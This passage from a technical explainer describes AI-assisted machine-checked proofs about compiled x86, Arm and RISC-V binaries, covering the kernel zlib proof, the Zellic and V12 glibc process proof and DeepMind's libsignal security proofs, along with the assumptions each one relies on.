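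Developers can reduce the work by keeping the same compiler and options for as long as possible. But they should not delay an urgent security patch until its proof is ready, so some users will run versions without a proof.

Theorem is offering to verify open-source projects for free, according to press accounts. This could especially help small projects, whose maintainers are often unpaid and may not have $2,000 for a proof. Large libraries would be expensive for Theorem. Its entire $6 million seed round would cover about 27 projects at the price it estimates for OpenSSL. Before accepting, a maintainer may want to ask whether the offer includes repairs for later releases.

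## Proofs about x86 and Arm binaries, October and November 2026

The library proofs are about RISC-V programs that contain a copy of musl. In a passage Leip quotes, Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm and link them dynamically to glibc. A dynamically linked program loads its libraries from separate files each time it starts.

Three groups published proofs in October and November 2026 that each fill part of this gap. Anthropic and Theorem included a proof about x86 code in their own project, Zellic and its partner V12 proved a property of an x86 program that uses glibc, and Google DeepMind proved security properties of Signal's messaging code on Arm.

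### Why x86 is harder to model

On RISC-V, an addition changes one register and moves the program counter to the next instruction. An x86 addition also sets six flags, which are single bits that later instructions can read. This is the effect of adding two one-byte registers, `al` and `bl`, that hold 200 and 100:

```text
add al, bl

al                      44           300 − 256
rest of register rax    unchanged    al is the lowest byte of rax
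carry flag              1            the sum did not fit in one byte
overflow flag           0            as signed numbers, −56 + 100 = 44 is correct
zero, sign, parity and
  auxiliary carry       0
program counter         up by 2      this instruction is two bytes long
```

If the same instruction worked on the lowest four bytes of `rax` instead of only the lowest byte, it would also set the upper four bytes to zero. A model has to define all these effects for every instruction, and x86 has well over a thousand kinds of instruction, compared with around two hundred for a typical RISC-V processor.

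x86 instructions also vary from one to 15 bytes in length, so their meaning depends on where the processor starts reading. The five bytes `B8 31 C0 C3 90` put a number in a register. If execution starts at the second byte instead, the processor sets that register to zero and returns from the function. A proof has to show that every jump and return lands at the start of an intended instruction.

The manuals leave some results undefined. For example, the overflow flag may have either value after a shift by more than one place. A conservative model allows both values, because a theorem that relied on one processor's behavior could be false on another.

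Arm is closer to RISC-V than x86 is. In 64-bit mode, all its instructions are four bytes long, and the company Arm publishes a machine-readable description of them. Intel and AMD describe x86 mainly in prose and informal pseudocode, so someone who wants a formal model has to interpret thousands of pages.

### Why glibc is harder than musl

glibc contains several versions of common functions and chooses between them when a program starts, according to the processor's features. This makes programs faster, but a proof then has to deal with hand-optimised code such as the 316-instruction `strcmp` in Leip's comparison, which can return from 12 different places.

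The musl version compares one character at a time, while the glibc version uses AVX-512, a set of x86 instructions that work on many bytes at once. Suppose such a function loads 32 bytes from each string and compares all 32 pairs. For `cat` and `car`, the result marks position 2 as the first difference, and the function returns 116 − 114 = 2, the difference between the codes for `t` and `r`. The proof has to show that the first marked position is the first place where the strings differ or end.

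The function also reads past the end of short strings. That is normally harmless, because processors control access to memory in blocks called pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. If a program can read the last byte of a string, it can read the rest of that page. But suppose `cat` starts at address 4,090 and the next page, which begins at 4,096, is not readable. A 32-byte load would reach address 4,121 and crash the program. The function can avoid this by checking the address `a` before loading:

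```text
a mod 4096 ≤ 4064
```

Here `a mod 4096` is 4,090, so the function has to use a slower method. The proof must cover both methods and show that the check comes before every load that could cross into another page. The invariant for musl's loop, that the first `k` characters match and none is zero, is not enough.

With dynamic linking, a proof would also have to cover the loader, which reads the library files, places them at addresses that usually change from run to run, and writes the addresses of their functions into tables. When the program calls `strcmp`, it jumps to the address stored in one of these tables. The proof would have to show that the loader fills in the tables correctly and that nothing changes the addresses later. It would also need to specify the exact library files or assume a contract for each function in them.

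### The kernel's zlib code

Anthropic and Theorem's x86 proof doesn't involve glibc, because it is about code inside the Linux kernel. The kernel has its own copy of zlib, whose functions work in memory supplied by the caller, so they don't need to allocate memory or make system calls. This probably made them a convenient first target.

To prove that the kernel's compiled code conforms to RFC 1950, as OpenNET reports, Claude wrote a formal definition of the zlib format and a model of x86, according to press accounts of the project's technical report. This is a stronger kind of result than the library theorems. For a decompressor, the two kinds could look like this:

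```text
No crash:
    for every input z, the function returns normally

Correct output, if there is room for it:
    if z represents the data x under the standard, the function returns x
    if z does not represent any data, the function reports an error
```

The difference matters for repeated text, which zlib shortens by referring back to earlier output. It can represent `abcabcabc` as the letters `abc` followed by an instruction to go back three places and copy six bytes. The copy has to reuse bytes it has just written. If an optimised function loads all six bytes before storing them, the last three will be whatever the output buffer held before. The function stays inside its buffers and returns normally, but the output is wrong, an error that only the second theorem rules out.

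The checksum at the end of a zlib file can hide a much rarer error. It uses two running sums, `s` and `t`. For each byte, the program adds the byte to `s` and then adds the new `s` to `t`. The standard takes the remainder of both sums on division by 65,521. Division is slow, so the usual code processes up to 5,552 bytes before taking the remainders. If both sums start at 65,520, their largest possible value, and all `n` bytes are 255, `t` reaches:

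```text
65,520 (n + 1) + 255 n (n + 1) / 2

n = 5,552:    4,294,690,200
n = 5,553:    4,296,171,735
```

A 32-bit number can hold at most 4,294,967,295. If a programmer had chosen 5,553, the sum could wrap around and the function would reject a valid file, but only when the data consisted almost entirely of 255s. A fuzzer would be unlikely to trigger this error. The correct-output proof would fail at that addition, because it has to show that the sum fits in 32 bits.

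The zlib theorem also rules out a compressor and decompressor that both copy their input unchanged. The round-trip theorem for lean-zip would hold for such a pair, even though other programs could not read the files.

The stronger theorem requires a longer specification, which may contain mistakes. For zlib, people can test the specification on the huge number of existing compressed files. Many libraries have no comparable standard, so this method would be hard to extend to all 123.

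### Testing the x86 model on Ubuntu

According to the press accounts, the project tested Claude's x86 model by using it to start the user programs of Ubuntu Linux one instruction at a time.

This is a demanding test of common instructions, because a program would probably soon crash or behave strangely if the model added numbers incorrectly or jumped to the wrong address. It is a weaker test of results that programs rarely use. For example, Ubuntu would start normally if the model set the wrong flag after an unusual shift and no program read that flag.

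The work also exposed errors in processor manuals and in processors themselves. An error in a manual is easy to copy into a processor model, especially if a language model writes the processor model from the manual. Testing against real hardware can reveal the error, and the author can then correct the processor model.

Errors in a processor are harder to deal with. In 2023 Tavis Ormandy of Google disclosed that some AMD processors could, in rare circumstances, fail to clear part of a large register. A program could then read another program's data there, including passwords. In a model that followed the manual, that part would hold zeros, so theorems based on the model would not apply to an affected chip in those circumstances. Adding the defect to the model would make every proof harder, so it is usually better for the manufacturer to fix or disable the faulty feature.

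### A Linux process from start to finish

On 30 October, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Zellic and V12 published a proof that does include glibc. They had started in mid-September, using frontier AI models with expert guidance. Leip believes their proof is the first published machine-checked proof about the complete run of a statically linked x86 glibc program as a Linux process.

The Lean proof covers the program's execution from `execve`, the system call that starts it, to the `exit_group` call. It first covers glibc's startup code, which chooses versions of functions and prepares storage for the program's thread, and then the program's own code, which allocates memory, reads input and writes output.

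The theorem is that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. It also allows a run to crash or get stuck in glibc's startup code before reaching `main`, but it limits what such a run can do, including what it can print. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out a program that always crashes at startup. Running the program can show that it reaches `main`, but not that it always will.

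The theorem also relies on several assumptions about the computer:

| Assumption | Runs that the theorem leaves out |
|---|---|
| The processor matches the one in the team's test machine | Runs on processors for which glibc may choose other functions |
| Linux never refuses a `brk` or `mmap` request | Runs in which Linux refuses the program more memory |
| The user has set no glibc tunables, which are settings that change how glibc behaves | Runs with such settings |
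| The vDSO, a small block of code that Linux adds to each process, is the one on the test system or is absent | Runs on Linux systems with a different vDSO |
| Nothing outside the process interferes with it | Runs in which a debugger, for example, changes the program's memory |

The first assumption is the most restrictive in practice. A software company doesn't know which processors its customers have, so it would need proofs for every version of a function that glibc might select. Each function has only a few versions, and many programs could share the proofs, but some versions are as complicated as the 316-instruction `strcmp`.

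The assumption about memory may hide bugs in how a program handles a failed allocation, which the RISC-V model's fixed memory budget can expose.

The tunables can also affect security. In 2023 the security company Qualys found a buffer overflow in the glibc code that reads them, which let an ordinary user take full control of many Linux systems. A theorem that assumes there are no tunables cannot rule out such a bug.

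The program has one thread and always loads at the same address, whereas most Linux distributions build programs that can load at a random address, which makes attacks harder. It is also statically linked, so although Zellic and V12 have dealt with x86 and much of glibc, they have not dealt with dynamic linking. Leip describes the release as a research preview. The release shows that such a proof is possible, but gives little evidence about how much work a large library would need.

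### Signal's security on Arm

On 10 November, Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal's machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit version of Arm. Libsignal is the main implementation of the protocol that the Signal app uses to encrypt messages. Google DeepMind chose a different kind of property from the absence of crashes, because a messaging program that never crashes could still send every message unencrypted.

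Two phones that use Signal first perform a handshake called PQXDH to agree on a secret key. It combines an older method with one designed to resist quantum computers. The phones then keep changing their keys by a method called the Triple Ratchet. Part of it works roughly like this, where `F` and `G` are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

```text
key for message i:       G(kᵢ)
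next secret:             kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ)
then delete kᵢ and the message key
```

Suppose a thief copies `k₃` from a phone. The thief can compute `k₄` and the keys for later messages, but can't work backwards to the keys for messages 1 and 2. To shut the thief out again, the phones regularly exchange new random values and mix them into the secret. The main properties that Chaudhuri and colleagues proved can be put informally as follows:

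| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | An attacker cannot learn the key that the phones agree on at the start |
| Authentication | A message that appears to come from a contact really does |
| Forward secrecy | Stealing today's keys does not reveal earlier messages |
| Post-compromise security | After a theft, the phones can become secure again by exchanging new secrets |

A small programming mistake can break these properties without causing a crash. If the code failed to delete `k₁`, every message would still arrive correctly, but a thief who later copied the phone's memory could read the whole chain from the first message.

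### Two ways to describe an attacker

A proof about secrecy must define what an attacker can do. A symbolic proof assumes that the cryptography is perfect. The attacker can intercept, change and replay messages, but can read an encrypted message only with its key. In a computational proof, the attacker can be any efficient algorithm that works on the actual bits. The proof shows that an attacker with a significant chance of defeating the protocol could also break one of the underlying cryptographic methods, which experts believe is infeasible.

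Computational proofs are usually more convincing because they make fewer idealised assumptions. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs about Signal cover only attackers with ordinary computers. A separate symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer. The evidence for quantum resistance is therefore narrower and rests on more idealised assumptions about the cryptography.

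People have been proving protocols secure for decades, but most of these proofs are about a description of the protocol on paper. A proof about the binary also has to show that the instructions carry out the protocol as described. For the ratchet, it would have to show that the bytes stored as the new secret equal `F(kᵢ)`. Proving only that the program stays within its buffers would be of little use here.

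### AlphaProof Code's gatekeeper

In DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, people guide one agent as it writes the specification in Lean. A team of other agents then searches for proofs without supervision. The gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved.

Reviewing that specification is a larger job for Signal than for the libraries, because no fuzz harness expresses a requirement such as forward secrecy.

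EconoTimes reports that the work took four weeks and that the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. As a check, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the binary, and the agents produced machine-checked proofs that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems. These proofs are better evidence than a failed attempt to verify the code, which might only mean that an agent had missed an invariant. But two bugs are a very small sample, and the team knew about both in advance.

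The project found no new flaws in the code it covered, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), whereas the library project found hundreds of bugs. The difference is unsurprising because cryptographers have studied Signal's protocol closely for years, and its library is written mostly in Rust, which prevents many memory errors.

### What the Signal proofs leave out

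The libsignal proofs cover a small command-line program that uses the library to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. They don't cover all of libsignal, and VPNLab.io lists group chats and the Android and iPhone apps among the exclusions. Most phones have Arm processors, and the proofs cover Arm code, but the apps contain different binaries, and an app's own code could leak a message after libsignal decrypts it.

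The proofs also exclude key generation. If an attacker can guess a phone's keys, the rest of the protocol offers little protection. A faulty change to Debian Linux's version of OpenSSL, discovered in 2008, had made keys guessable by leaving only 32,768 possible keys of each common type and size. The proofs also don't cover side channels, such as small differences in response time.

Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. VPNLab.io reports that DeepMind makes the broader claim that nobody had previously formally verified an implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol by any method.

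The broader claim is doubtful, because others had already proved security properties of protocols at the level of machine code. In a doctoral thesis at Saarland University, Nasrabadi (2025) presents CryptoBap, a framework for verifying security properties directly on the Arm and RISC-V machine code of protocol implementations. Nasrabadi and colleagues applied it in 2023 to WireGuard, a popular protocol for private networks. The Signal proofs cover a more complicated protocol and a wider range of properties, and Lean checks them. DeepMind's advance is therefore probably in the scale and depth of the result.

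### How the proofs compare

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, DeepMind's announcement (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), puts the Signal proofs at "over three million" lines, perhaps because its figure covers only part of the text. The technical report gives 6.5 million lines, almost nine times the average length of the 239 library proofs.

Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty, so the properties proved and the trusted parts matter more in a comparison. A dash in the table marks a missing figure. Every effort also relies on a proof kernel and a physical processor.

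| Effort | Processor | Property | Was the code changed? | Proof size | Other trusted parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library harnesses | RISC-V | No crash or detected memory error for inputs under 64 MB | For some targets, but not for the 60 published first | 180 million lines of Rocq | Processor and Linux models; generated theorem statements |
| Linux kernel's zlib | x86 | Conforms to the zlib standard | No change reported | — | Claude's x86 model; formal definition of the format |
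| Zellic and V12 | x86 | Every run that reaches `main` ends as specified | No change to glibc reported | — | Processor and Linux models; theorem statement; assumptions about the computer |
| libsignal | Arm | Secrecy and authentication in one-to-one chats, including after a theft of keys | No | 6.5 million lines of Lean | 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model; assumptions about the cryptography |
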